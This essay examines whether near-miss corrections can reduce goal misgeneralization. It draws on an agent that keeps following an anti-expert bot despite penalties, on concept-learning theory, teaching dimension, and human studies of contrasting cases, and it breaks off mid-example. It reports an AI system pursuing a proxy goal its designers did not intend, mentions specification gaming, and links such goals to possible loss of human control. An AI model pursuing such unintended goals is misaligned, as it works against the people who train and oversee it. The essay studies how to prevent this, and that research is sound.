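# Can near-miss corrections pin down intended goals and reduce goal misgeneralization?

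## What are goal misgeneralization and near-miss corrections?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designer intended, even though its training feedback was correct. A proxy goal differs from the intended goal but leads to nearly the same behaviour in training. As long as both goals lead to the same behaviour, correct feedback fits both, and the designer cannot tell from good behaviour which one the system has learned. The difference appears later, in a situation that training did not include.

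A near-miss correction is feedback that gives a learner an acceptable and an unacceptable version of nearly the same case, each labeled as such. The idea dates to work on concept learning around 1970. It is appealing for goal misgeneralization because, if nothing in training separated two goals, a trainer could look for a small change to a case that does. Whether this works depends partly on logic and partly on how neural networks learn.

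Much of the discussion uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Reward is the number that the training procedure assigns to the system's actions. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to its next action. The training distribution is the range of situations used in training and how often each kind occurs.

### An agent that followed the wrong partner

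*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained at Google DeepMind to cross a simulated landscape and visit coloured spheres in a cyclic order. The order is random in each episode, and the agent has to discover it. The first sphere it enters earns +1. Each later sphere earns +1 if it follows the order and −1 if it doesn't, and a wrong sphere counts as a new start. Visiting the spheres in reverse order earns the same reward. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a rewarded order is therefore 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

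Since guessing the order works poorly, the designers gave the agent a bot scripted to walk the correct order. During training the bot disappeared and came back at random, so the agent had to remember the route as well as follow it. The agent got no reward for staying close to the bot, but an extra training signal made the network predict the bot's position so that the agent would attend to it. The agent learned to follow the bot very faithfully. In 1,000 trials where the bot demonstrated one of the two rewarded directions, every circuit that the agent completed correctly went the way the bot had gone.

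In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and earned far less reward than a policy that moves at random. It had the information to do better, because it observes its past reward. The designers would have wanted it to follow the anti-expert to the first couple of spheres, notice the penalty, and start exploring on its own.

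It is hard to tell exactly which proxy goal the agent learned. "Follow the partner" explains the anti-expert test. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) reports a further test in which the bot showed a wrong circuit for half the episode and then vanished, and the agent kept walking the wrong circuit alone. "Repeat the last route you saw" fits that result better. It is still unclear whether the agent remembers a path over the ground or an order of colours. To find out, someone would have to move the spheres at the moment the bot leaves.

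Shah and colleagues call a network's behaviour consistent with a goal if the network performs the corresponding task well in a given setting, without further tuning. They don't assume that the network represents the goal internally or has anything like a desire. The difficulty is that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour.

Many of Shah and colleagues' other examples were deliberately set up to fail, but this one turned up in a system that another team had built for a different purpose. It therefore shows that the failure can arise without anyone trying to cause it, although one agent can't show how often that happens.

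### Lost skill and wrong reward

Shah and colleagues count a failure in a new setting as goal misgeneralization only if the system could pursue the intended goal there after a little tuning, and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. When they flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of skill rather than goal misgeneralization. Competently pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than losing skill. An agent that is stuck or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, while one that competently follows an anti-expert gets a large negative score.

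The other related failure is a wrongly specified reward. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to the bot, following an anti-expert would have earned reward, and the fault would lie in the scoring rule. Exploiting such a fault is called specification gaming. In the actual case, the rule was right because it rewarded only correct spheres. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified, not incorrect. Rewriting the rule would therefore not help, but applying it in different situations might.

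Goal misgeneralization is harder to separate from wrong feedback when nobody writes the reward rule by hand. Developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from human labels or comparisons to score behaviour, and then use its scores to train another system. If the reward model learns a proxy goal from correct human labels, the same mistake is misgeneralization in the reward model and wrong feedback for the system trained on its scores.

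The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, separates the two failures in the same way. Its example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that ran to the place where a coin had always been. According to the report, both failures can give a system goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and such goals are one factor that makes a loss of human control more likely. Expert opinion on the prospect of losing control varies greatly. The report calls alignment in general "an open scientific problem" and lists diversifying the training environment as one potentially promising direction. This advice doesn't specify which kind of diversity to add, and near misses are one option.

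### Building the examples

A near miss is an unacceptable example that differs from an acceptable one as little as possible, ideally in one feature. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) traces the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work, in which a program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. A varied positive is an acceptable example that has been changed in features that should not matter and is still labelled acceptable. A distinguishing case is a situation in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour.

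We can construct all of these with the sphere agent. In an ordinary training episode in a world with four spheres, the bot and the agent both visit the spheres in the order that earns reward.

| | Order that pays | Bot's circuit | Agent's circuit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episode | red, green, blue, yellow | red, green, blue, yellow | red, green, blue, yellow | acceptable |
| Near miss | red, blue, green, yellow | red, green, blue, yellow | red, green, blue, yellow | unacceptable |
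| Varied positive | red, green, blue, yellow | red, blue, green, yellow | red, green, blue, yellow | acceptable |

In the near miss, the landscape, the bot's route and the agent's route are the same as in the ordinary episode, and only the hidden order has changed. The circuit that earned four points before now scores +1, −1, +1, −1, because each wrong sphere resets the count and the next sphere then earns a point. The agent's error is that it kept following the bot after the first penalty. Entering the green sphere second was not an error, because the agent could not yet have known better. The near miss becomes a near-miss correction when it is given together with the ordinary episode and both are labelled. The correction shows that following the bot is not enough for success.

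In the varied positive, the partner bot is wrong, and the agent ignores it and goes round correctly. The label stays "acceptable", so following the partner isn't necessary for a good outcome either. Following the partner is a spurious feature in this task because it correlates with success in training but doesn't make the outcome good.

A distinguishing case has no row in the table because it is a situation, not a labelled example. Any episode with a wrong bot becomes a distinguishing case once the first penalty arrives, because the intended goal then requires exploring while the proxy goal requires staying with the bot. The episode need not resemble anything in training. For example, an episode with an anti-expert in a larger world with six spheres and rougher ground is a distinguishing case, but it differs from the ordinary episode in too many ways to provide a near miss.

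An unacceptable example can also be close to an acceptable one without falling in a distinguishing case. Suppose the bot visits the spheres in the right order and the agent swaps two of them on its own. The episode closely resembles the ordinary one and is unacceptable, but it doesn't separate the two goals, because the agent has both visited the spheres in the wrong order and strayed from its partner. We would expect a beginner with a reliable partner to make errors of this kind. The penalties for them were correct, but they counted against straying as much as against the wrong order.

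That helps explain how the agent could train for so long without losing the proxy goal. Its designers varied the size of the world, the bumpiness of the ground, the obstacles, the speed of the bot and how often it vanished, but not whether the bot was right. Bhoopchand and colleagues find the agent's behaviour unsurprising because it had only met near-perfect experts. They suggest, but do not test, training with noisy experts and with experts that have other objectives.

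### The hopeful argument

In *Lecture 15* of his course on artificial intelligence, Winston argues for teaching with near misses, which are non-examples that differ from an example in only one respect. He concludes that this respect must be important, because nothing else explains the change of label. His learner can therefore "learn something definite from every example", whereas a neural network may need thousands of examples and learn very little from each.

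The same argument applies to goals. Whether an outcome is good depends on some features of the case and not on others. Suppose two cases differ in only one feature, and a trainer who knows the intended goal correctly labels one acceptable and the other unacceptable. This pair rules out every goal that ignores that feature, because such a goal would judge both cases the same way. If the cases differed in ten features, the pair would be much less informative, because the learner could tell that at least one of the ten matters but not which.

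The second argument, which is more attractive for safety, is that near misses seem to require less foresight than diverse training data. Shah and colleagues see a core difficulty with diverse data: trainers must foresee every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. But if the learner is choosing between goals, a near-miss pair that rules out "follow the partner" in one small flat world rules it out everywhere, including in worlds that no trainer has imagined. The trainer would need to know which wrong goal to exclude, but not where it would cause harm.

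This argument runs together three claims that can come apart:

1. Near misses rule out more rival goals than other negative examples do.
2. Near misses leave only one goal.
3. A network trained on near misses adopts that goal.

Whether a near miss rules out more rivals than another example depends on the hypothesis space, the set of goals or concepts that the learner can consider. Whether two cases differ in only one respect also depends on how they are described. Someone who describes the sphere world by landscape, route and rewarded order will find one difference between the ordinary episode and its near miss. But a network that takes in the scene moment by moment also receives a different stream of rewards, which it may treat as a separate feature.

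Leaving only one goal is a far stronger result than ruling one out. The near miss in the table rules out "always follow the partner". It leaves "visit the spheres in the right order", but it also leaves "keep the displayed reward high", which agrees with that goal in every episode where the display is accurate, and "follow any partner except one that behaves like this bot in this world". Further pairs could rule out each of these rivals, if the trainer thinks of them. Whether the process ever ends depends on how many goals the hypothesis space contains.

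Which goal a network adopts depends on the training process, not on the examples alone. When two functions fit the training data equally well, Shah and colleagues attribute the choice between them to chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. A set of labels can show which goals it contradicts, but not whether a network will give up the proxy goal in response. The network could instead keep the proxy goal and memorize the corrected cases.

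## How does a near miss narrow what a learner can infer?

Winston's arch program is the easiest learner to follow because each example changes its description in one place, which anyone can inspect.

### Winston's arch program

Winston wrote the program for his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). The program turned each scene into a network, with a node for every block and labelled links for relations such as support and contact. Winston built in the ability to recognise these relations, so the program only had to learn which ones make something an arch.

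Minsky and Papert, in *Vision and Description*, take the program through four scenes. The first shows a block resting on two supports. The teacher says that this is an arch, and the program stores the whole network under that name. In the second scene, the two supports touch. The stored arch is the closest match, so the program tentatively identifies this scene as an arch too. When the teacher says that it isn't one, the program compares the two networks, finds the contact between the supports, and adds a "rejection pointer" to that relation, so that a structure whose supports touch no longer matches.

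In the third scene the support relations are missing, and the teacher again says this is not an arch. The program adds an "enforcement pointer" to support, which changes it from something the first arch happened to have into something every arch must have.

The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program has to loosen its description. Winston had it search its memory for the smallest class that contains both shapes, which was "prism". The description "brick or wedge" would have covered only the shapes it had seen. If the teacher had used a pyramid instead of a wedge, the smallest class would have been "object", which includes every block. The program therefore infers more than the example shows, and how much more depends on the classes someone put in its memory.

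Winston's preference for one difference at a time makes sense because the program keeps only one description of an arch. Suppose the second scene had shown touching supports with the top block lying on the ground beside them. The label "not an arch" would then fit three explanations: contact is forbidden, support is required, or both. The program would have to choose one and use it to classify later scenes.

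A difference between two scenes counts only if it appears in the network. Minsky and Papert show two arches that look quite different as pictures but produce the same network, because the network records only relative positions. A teacher who wants to change exactly one thing therefore has to know how the program describes a scene. McLure and colleagues list this requirement among the system's important limitations.

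Some features stay unsettled throughout a lesson. *mega recitation 7 near misses arch learning*, a class on Winston's program at MIT, gives the example of a learner that has seen only blue lamps. The learner ignores colour until it meets a red lamp that otherwise matches its model and learns that this lamp is a near miss. It may then require blue. Before the red lamp, the model looked the same as it would have if colour didn't matter, so a single description can't show whether a feature is irrelevant or just hasn't been tested yet.

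### Sixteen goals that fit one success

A learner can avoid this problem by keeping every hypothesis that still fits. The method in *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) starts with a set of candidate rules and, after each new instance, eliminates those that conflict with it. The remaining candidates are the version space. Mitchell discusses the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

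A small example makes it possible to count the candidates. Suppose that an agent plays a platform game and its designer wants it to touch a coin. In training the coin always lies at the right end of the level, beside a wall, and the agent always clears the enemies on its way there. Four yes/no features describe how an episode ends:

- the agent touches the coin
- it is at the right end
- it is beside a wall
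- no enemies are left

A goal here is any list of features that must all hold. With four features, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible goals, from the empty list, which every episode satisfies, to the list of all four. An ordinary successful episode has all four features, so it satisfies all 16 goals, and even a thousand more like it would not rule any out.

Now the trainer adds a near miss. The agent stands at the right end, beside the wall, with no enemies left, but it hasn't touched the coin. The trainer labels the episode a failure. This rules out the eight goals that don't require touching the coin, including "go to the right end", because the episode satisfies all of them. The eight goals that require touching the coin remain.

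By contrast, a failure might lack three features. For example, the agent has cleared the enemies but stands in the middle of the level, away from any wall and without the coin. Any goal that requires at least one of these missing features can explain the failure. This rules out only the empty list and "clear the enemies", leaving 14 goals, including "go to the right end".

A success that lacks the same number of features is far more informative. Suppose the agent touches a coin in the middle of the level, away from any wall, with enemies still around, and the trainer labels this a success. This rules out every goal that requires the right end, the wall or the absence of enemies, leaving only "touch the coin" and the empty list. The coin near miss eliminates the empty list, so the two examples leave one goal out of 16.

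In general, if k of the four features are missing, a failure eliminates 2⁴⁻ᵏ goals and a success leaves 2⁴⁻ᵏ. The last column below gives the average number of goals left if all 16 are equally likely to be the intended one.

| Features missing | Goals left after a failure | Goals left after a success | Average left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 14.1 |

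The average matters when whoever picks the episode doesn't know its label in advance, for example when a program chooses cases and a person judges them. Changing one feature is then the best choice, because it halves the set whichever label the episode gets. A trainer who already knows the intended goal can do better by constructing a successful episode with as few other features as possible.

### Near failures and far successes

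A failure is most informative when it is close to a known success, because at least one of the few features it lacks must have been necessary. Successes are most informative when they are far from the known one, since the learner can then rule out many missing features as unnecessary.

Another way to see this is to track the strictest and loosest goals that still fit. After the first success, the strictest goal requires all four features and the loosest requires none. The coin near miss tightens the loosest goal to "touch the coin". The success with only the coin relaxes the strictest goal to "touch the coin" as well, so only that goal remains. The far failure also tightens the loosest goal, but it leaves three alternatives, each requiring a different one of the missing features.

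No failure can rule out the strictest goal, which requires all four features, because every failure lacks at least one of them. Near misses alone therefore can't show that a feature is irrelevant. In the coin example, the ordinary episode has only one near miss, because removing any other feature leaves a success. Once the trainer has shown that near miss, eight goals remain, and no further failure can reduce that number. One of the eight is "touch the coin at the right end", and an agent with that goal has no reason to pick up a coin in the middle of the level.

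A varied positive is therefore just as important as a near miss. The near miss eliminates the proxy goal that leaves out the coin. But no matter how many mistakes a trainer collects, goals that ask for the coin plus something that merely came with it will remain until a varied positive eliminates them.

The same failure can be a far failure or a near miss, depending on which successes the learner has already seen. Suppose the intended goal is "touch the coin and clear the enemies", and the trainer shows a success with only those two features, which leaves four possible goals. The trainer then shows a failure in which the agent has only cleared the enemies. This episode lacks three of the ordinary episode's features, and on its own it would leave 14 of the 16 goals. But it lacks only the coin compared with the success just shown, and it cuts the four remaining goals to two.

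This counting assumes every label is correct. If the trainer wrongly labels the coin-only episode a failure, the learner removes the intended goal, "touch the coin", from the version space, and no later example can restore it.

### When the learner can consider more rules

The 16 goals leave out many rules, such as "touch the coin or clear the enemies" and "touch the coin unless it lies beside a wall". If the learner can instead consider any rule that sorts episodes into successes and failures, it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules to choose from, because four features give 16 possible episodes and each can be a success or a failure.

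The ordinary success cuts these to 32,768, the coin near miss to 16,384 and the coin-only success to 8,192. A far failure would also have halved the set. For any new episode, the remaining rules can be paired so that the two rules in each pair disagree only on that episode. Its label therefore eliminates one rule from each pair, no matter how far the episode is from a known success.

This learner also can't generalise. For any episode the trainer hasn't labelled, half of the remaining rules classify it as a success and half as a failure. The trainer has to label all 16 episodes before a single rule remains, which leaves no new episodes to apply it to.

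A fairly weak assumption restores the advantage of near misses: the learner considers only rules under which gaining a feature never turns a success into a failure. Of the 65,536 rules, 168 satisfy it, and the ordinary success leaves 167 of them. The coin near miss cuts the 167 to 19, because an episode that fails with every feature except the coin must also fail with fewer of those features. The far failure, with only the enemies cleared, cuts the 167 to 147. Together, the coin near miss and the coin-only success again leave just "touch the coin".

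So whether near misses rule out more rivals than other negative examples depends on the learner. They do for a learner that considers lists of requirements, and even more so for one that assumes extra features never hurt. They don't for a learner that considers every possible rule and prefers none. A large neural network can represent all 65,536 rules in this example, so any advantage has to come from its inductive bias.

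### How many examples a teacher needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, give a general measure for problems of this kind. A teaching sequence for a concept is a series of labelled examples that fits this concept and no other in the hypothesis space. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis space C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the concept that is hardest to teach:

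TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

In Goldman and Kearns's teaching model, the teacher knows the target and picks the examples. Those examples must identify the target for any learner that only considers hypotheses consistent with what it has seen. This condition prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in which the choice of examples reveals the target.

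For lists of required features, they prove that a goal with r relevant features out of n takes min(r + 1, n) examples. The teacher first shows a success that has only the relevant features, so the learner can infer that the others are unnecessary. The teacher then shows r near misses, each a failure that differs from that success only in lacking one relevant feature. If all n features are relevant, the teacher can skip the success, because there are no irrelevant features to rule out.

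A teacher needs at least r failures. With only r − 1, a learner can pick one relevant feature missing from each failure and combine these into a list. The list rejects every failure and fits the examples, but it has at most r − 1 features, so it leaves out at least one relevant feature.

The number of examples saved grows with the number of features. If only one of 20 features matters, two well-chosen examples, a near miss and a far success, identify the right list out of 1,048,576 possible ones. A trainer who starts from an episode with all 20 features and changes one at a time needs 20 examples, one near miss and 19 successes. Most of the saving comes from the far success, which replaces those 19 successes.

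Goldman and Kearns find the same pattern for numerical features. If the acceptable cases form a box in d dimensions, the teaching dimension is 2 + 2d. The teacher shows two opposite corners as successes and, for each side of the box, a failure one step outside it. In one dimension, the box is a range. To teach that speeds from 20 to 60 are acceptable, the teacher gives the endpoints, 20 and 60, as successes and the nearest whole-number speeds outside the range, 19 and 61, as failures.

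Goals that allow alternatives are harder to pin down. For example, "touch the coin, or clear the enemies while beside a wall" has two alternatives and names three features in total. Goldman and Kearns show that a goal with k alternatives naming ℓ features in total needs at most ℓ + k examples, provided that gaining a feature never turns a success into a failure. The example goal therefore needs at most five. But the learner has to know k in advance, because a teacher can make it add an alternative by showing a success that the others don't cover, but can't stop it from adding more alternatives than the goal contains.

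Their most discouraging example has one rule that accepts every case and, for each case, a rule that accepts everything except that case. Each accepted case the teacher shows eliminates only the rule that excludes it, so teaching the rule without exceptions requires showing every case. A rule with an exception can be taught by showing only the exception. Likewise, if the alternatives to "touch the coin" are versions that each go wrong in exactly one of the 16 episodes, teaching the clean goal takes 16 examples, while teaching any flawed version takes one.

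In that space, however, a learner needs few random examples to be right about most cases, because the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is only 1. This dimension, the usual measure for such learning, is the size of the largest set of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. The guarantee does little to address goal misgeneralization, because it covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, and goal misgeneralization appears when the distribution changes.

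The assumption that extra features never hurt doesn't guarantee a short lesson either. Suppose the goal is to achieve at least two of the four features. If the learner considers all 168 rules in which extra features never hurt, the teacher has to show each of the six episodes with exactly two features as a success and each of the four with exactly one as a failure, which is ten of the 16 possible episodes. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that the teaching dimension rises exponentially with the number of features, even if the learner considers only rules with a fairly short formula made of "and" and "or".

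The teacher wants the smallest set of cases that together contradict every rival. Goldman and Kearns point out that finding this set is the minimum set cover problem, for which no fast general method is known. The teacher can instead keep choosing the case that eliminates the most remaining rivals, which produces a list longer than the shortest possible one by at most a logarithmic factor. The teacher still needs a list of rivals to start from.

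A learner with the right preferences needs fewer examples. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with one by Natarajan, whose learner always picks the most specific hypothesis that fits. Such a learner can infer "touch the coin" from the coin-only success, without a near miss, because the only other goal that fits accepts everything. A learner that prefers the loosest goal that fits can infer it from the coin near miss alone. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists several later models of teaching, including one based on the learner's preferences.

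### A program that finds its own near misses

McLure and colleagues remove the need for a teacher who knows how the learner describes a scene. Their program, ALIGN, receives labelled examples in any order and looks for near misses among those it has stored. *Combining progressive alignment and near-misses to learn concepts from sketches* (2010) describes an earlier version and calls this automatic search a significant advance over Winston's model.

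When ALIGN receives a new example, say an arch, it retrieves similar examples with a different label, such as a bridge. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, it treats the two as a near-miss pair and matches their parts. Each relation that holds only in the arch becomes a hypothesis about what an arch must have, and each relation that holds only in the bridge becomes a hypothesis about what an arch can't have.

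These pairs are much messier than Winston's. A sketch in the first experiment has 31 recorded facts on average, so two sketches can easily differ in several ways, and most of the resulting hypotheses about what matters may be wrong. ALIGN uses further, varied examples of arches to remove the wrong ones. It merges similar arches into a general description and drops any supposed requirement that one of them lacks.

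The first experiment used 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles, quadrilaterals, and skeletal arms and legs, including 16 false examples such as structures that are nearly arches. Each program had to choose one of six labels or none, and chance accuracy was 21%. One comparison program copied the label of the most similar stored example, and another merged similar examples into prototypes without using near misses. Both reached 55% accuracy. ALIGN improved on them by 7%, which is at most about three more correct answers on 44 sketches.

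The gain was larger in the second experiment, which used 60 examples of islands, bays, straits and similar features circled on maps from a strategy game. ALIGN reached 77%, compared with 62% for prototypes alone and 53% for copying the most similar example. The difference between the first two is about nine examples. Those two figures are each program's best result across a range of similarity thresholds, so results might be worse with a threshold fixed in advance.

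These comparisons show that near misses help a learner that otherwise only generalises from similar examples, but they don't directly compare near misses with an equal number of more distant negatives. Varying the threshold comes closest to such a test. With a low threshold, ALIGN also compared examples that had little in common and produced more hypotheses, most of them about incidental differences. With a high threshold, it formed smaller groups of successes and had less to prune the bad hypotheses with. McLure and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between the two.

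ALIGN uses a fixed vocabulary of relations, and its rules about what a category must or can't have are simple enough for near misses to be informative. It also needs far fewer examples than neural networks do. Its results therefore support the logic of near misses for learners like Winston's, but they can't show how a neural network would respond to the same pairs.

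## What do studies of human learning show about contrasting cases?

Teachers also use contrasting examples, and their students can consider far more hypotheses than Winston's program could. Researchers can't see what an example changed in a student's mind, so they infer it from how the student handles new problems.

### Learning to see a difference

The psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson argued in 1955 that perceptual learning consists largely of noticing differences we previously overlooked. In one of their experiments, people looked at a scribble and then tried to pick it out of a pack of very similar ones. They improved with repetition, although nobody told them which choices were right.

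Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, describe a later experiment in which adults learned names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, one group spent 12 minutes copying the letters, another spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other, and a third did no preparation. The contrasting group learned the names faster than the other two groups, which took equally long, so exposure to the letters alone didn't help. Contrasting them seems to have drawn attention to features such as stroke length, which made the letters harder to confuse.

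In research on teaching, contrasting cases are examples that a teacher sets side by side so that learners notice features of this kind. The term is broader than "near miss" because the cases may differ in several ways at once, and the teacher doesn't have to label any of them acceptable or unacceptable.

### Cases and explanations

Schwartz and Bransford used contrasting cases to teach concepts from psychology. In the most tightly controlled of their three experiments, 36 college sophomores studied four concepts about how expectations shape memory. One concept was that people tend to remember obstacles to a goal. The cases were simplified data from earlier studies. For example, people who had read about a visit to the doctor forgot most of the unusual events but remembered that the patient had forgotten his wallet.

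Two groups of students spent 80 minutes looking for patterns in these data and graphing them, without any explanation. A third group spent the time reading and summarizing a chapter that explained the concepts. Two days later, the third group and one of the first two groups heard a 30-minute lecture, while the remaining group went back to the data. A week after that, all the students predicted the results of a new experiment, and the researchers counted how many of the four concepts each student applied.

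| First session | Second session | Concepts applied a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed cases | Lecture | 43.8% |
| Analysed cases | Analysed the same cases again | 16.7% |
| Summarized a chapter | Lecture | 14.6% |

Each group had 12 students, so these percentages amount to 21, 8 and 7 correct applications out of a possible 48. No group heard only the lecture. But the chapter group had the lecture plus another explanation and still did poorly, so a lecture alone would probably not have done better.

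The successful group did better even though it noted fewer of the target ideas in its first session than the students who summarized the chapter (52% compared with 67%). In an earlier experiment with 18 graduate students, those who missed a pattern in the cases still had a 44% chance of applying the concept after reading about it. The chance was 11% for students who left a concept out of their chapter summary. Schwartz and Bransford conclude that analysing cases prepares people to understand an explanation, including the parts about patterns they had missed.

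Contrasting cases alone did little here, even though they contained the relevant patterns, possibly because the students lacked the right hypothesis. They could see that people remembered the forgotten wallet, but until the lecture they may not have considered that people remember obstacles to a goal. Examples can only help learners choose among hypotheses they are able to consider.

The choice of test also mattered. In the first experiment, students answered 93% of true-or-false questions about the concepts correctly whether or not they had analysed the relevant cases, and only the prediction task showed a difference.

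### The same examples, used differently

The educational psychologist John Sweller objected that experiments like these changed several things at once, so nobody could tell whether the contrasting cases or the timing of the explanation had helped. In response, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) gave both groups the same cases in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*.

Their first experiment taught density and speed to 128 eighth-grade students. In one worksheet, companies pack clowns into buses, and each company has its own degree of crowding. Two of the buses carry the same number of clowns but differ in size, so a student who looks only at the number of clowns can't explain why one is more crowded. One group learned the formula for density first, then applied it to the buses. The other group invented its own index of crowding and heard a lecture on ratios only after four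 such tasks.

A day after the clown task, the students redrew the worksheet from memory. Later they solved ordinary word problems about density and speed. Three weeks after the lessons ended, a biology test included a problem about the stiffness of trampolines. Nobody had taught them about stiffness, but like density and speed, it depends on a ratio, in this case between the number of people on the trampoline and how far the mat stretches.

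| | Invented first | Told first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios reproduced in the redrawn worksheet | 76% | 52% |
| Surface details reproduced | 27% | 31% |
| Word problems solved | 70% | 75% |
| Ratios used for the trampolines | 54% | 23% |

The differences in word problems and surface details were not statistically significant, but the other two were. A second experiment with 120 students gave nearly the same result, with 65% and 66% on word problems but 51% and 23% on the trampolines. Inventing first helped students with low science grades about as much as those with high grades.

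Students who didn't use ratios on the trampoline problem often judged stiffness by a single feature, such as the number of people. The word problems hadn't exposed this weakness, because students could solve them by putting the given numbers into a formula. Knowing the formula also didn't mean that students had noticed the ratios. Among the told-first students, those who wrote the formula on their redrawn worksheet reproduced 57% of the ratios, compared with 51% for the others.

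This experiment shows that learners can come away from the same examples with different knowledge, depending on what they do with them. Schwartz and colleagues think the told-first students concentrated on applying the formula to one problem at a time and so had little reason to compare the buses. Because both groups worked with the same cases, the experiment can't show how much contrasting cases add to a lesson.

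### Examples that allow only one interpretation

Siegfried Engelmann and Douglas Carnine, who developed a highly scripted method of teaching, set out rules in *Theory of Instruction* (1982) for choosing examples. They wanted teachers to present a concept through a set of examples that admits only one interpretation, and they called this faultless communication. If a child can interpret the examples in two ways and picks the wrong one, Engelmann and Carnine blame the examples.

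In their method, the teacher shows where a concept stops by presenting two examples that differ as little as possible and labeling them differently, and shows how far it extends by presenting examples that differ as much as possible and labeling them the same.

Suppose a teacher wants to teach a child the word "on". The teacher puts a block on a table and says that it is on, then lifts it slightly and says that it is not on. The block, the table and the teacher's wording stay the same, so only the contact has changed. But the child might still think that "on" applies only to blocks or tables, so the teacher also shows a hat on a head, a cup on a shelf and a fly on a wall.

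Near failures and far successes play the same separate roles here as they did when we counted the goals in the coin game. Engelmann and Carnine arrived at this division as a practical rule for lessons. Their rule is stricter than Schwartz and Bransford's contrasting cases, because the teacher labels every example and tries to leave nothing for the child to discover in the data.

A faultless set of examples leaves only one interpretation, but a learner may still not adopt it. Engelmann and Carnine assume a learner who can pick up any quality the examples show and will extend it to new examples that share it. If a child fails after a faultless presentation, they look for the cause in the child's skills or attention.

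### How much comparison helps

The most direct test of near misses with people is a 1992 experiment by Mary Gick and Katherine Paterson. According to Schwartz and colleagues, contrasts that differed on a single dimension helped people form a general description of a problem and apply it to new problems.

Most studies of comparison use pairs that are less similar than near misses. Smith and Gentner (2014), in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories*, deliberately chose examples that were not near misses, because many important categories don't provide any. They gave 152 adults one description of a positive feedback system and one of a negative feedback system. In positive feedback, an increase leads to further increases, as when cancer cells produce hormones that cause more cancer cells to grow. In negative feedback, an increase triggers something that reduces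 it. They labeled the descriptions only "System A" and "System B", so familiar names couldn't help the participants.

Half of the participants listed similarities between the systems before listing differences, and the others listed only differences. Listing similarities first made people more likely to find the key difference (57% compared with 28%). Smith and Gentner propose that people have to match the parts of two systems before they can see which matching parts behave differently. In a near-miss pair, the parts are easy to match, and there are few other differences to distract from the key one.

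Everyone then classified 16 new scenarios. Those who had found the key difference got 79% right, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. But the researchers didn't assign people to notice the difference, so those who noticed it may have been more careful or more able. The researchers did assign some people to list similarities, but this had no significant direct effect on classification. Its direct and indirect effects add up to a gain of only about three percentage points. The group that listed similarities also spent longer on the descriptions, which could explain why more of its members found the difference.

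*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined the results of 57 experiments. On average, people who compared cases scored half a standard deviation higher than people who studied in other ways (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who compared cases did better than about 69% of the people who studied in other ways.

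Results varied widely across the 57 experiments. In 24 of them, the confidence interval extended below zero, so the data were compatible with no benefit. Four experiments had slightly negative estimates, the lowest being −0.21. Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments had some of the largest effects, from 1.46 to 1.77, so they aren't typical of what comparison achieves.

This average is also weak evidence about near misses, because in 36 of the experiments learners looked only for similarities, usually between two examples of the same concept. Just one experiment included a task in which learners looked only for differences, and its average effect was −0.10, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.15. The meta-analysis gives much better support for comparing varied positives than for contrasting positives with minimally different negatives.

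Alfieri and colleagues found larger benefits when learners looked for similarities, when they received the general principle after comparing the cases, when the material was perceptual and when the test came immediately. The studies also differed in other ways, so these conditions may not have caused the larger benefits. Only seven of the experiments gave any learners a principle afterwards, and three of those were by Schwartz and Bransford, so the finding about principles is not independent support for their work.

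### When the learner knows that a teacher chose the examples

A person can also learn from the fact that a teacher picked one example rather than another. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, give a mathematical model of this, in which the teacher and the learner each take the other into account. If h is a hypothesis and d is the set of examples, then:

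P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first line, the teacher favours examples that make the learner believe the right hypothesis. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples, and Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. In the second line, the learner starts from each hypothesis's prior plausibility, P(h), and favours hypotheses for which a helpful teacher would have chosen these examples. A solution to the model must satisfy both lines.

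A small game shows the effect. Three squares lie in a row, and the teacher has in mind one or more adjacent squares. The six possible answers are equally likely at first. The teacher labels two squares "in" or "out", and the learner has to guess the third. If the teacher labels the left square "in" and the right square "out", the answer is either the left square alone or the left and middle squares. A learner who thinks the teacher chose which squares to label at random gives each answer a probability of 50%.

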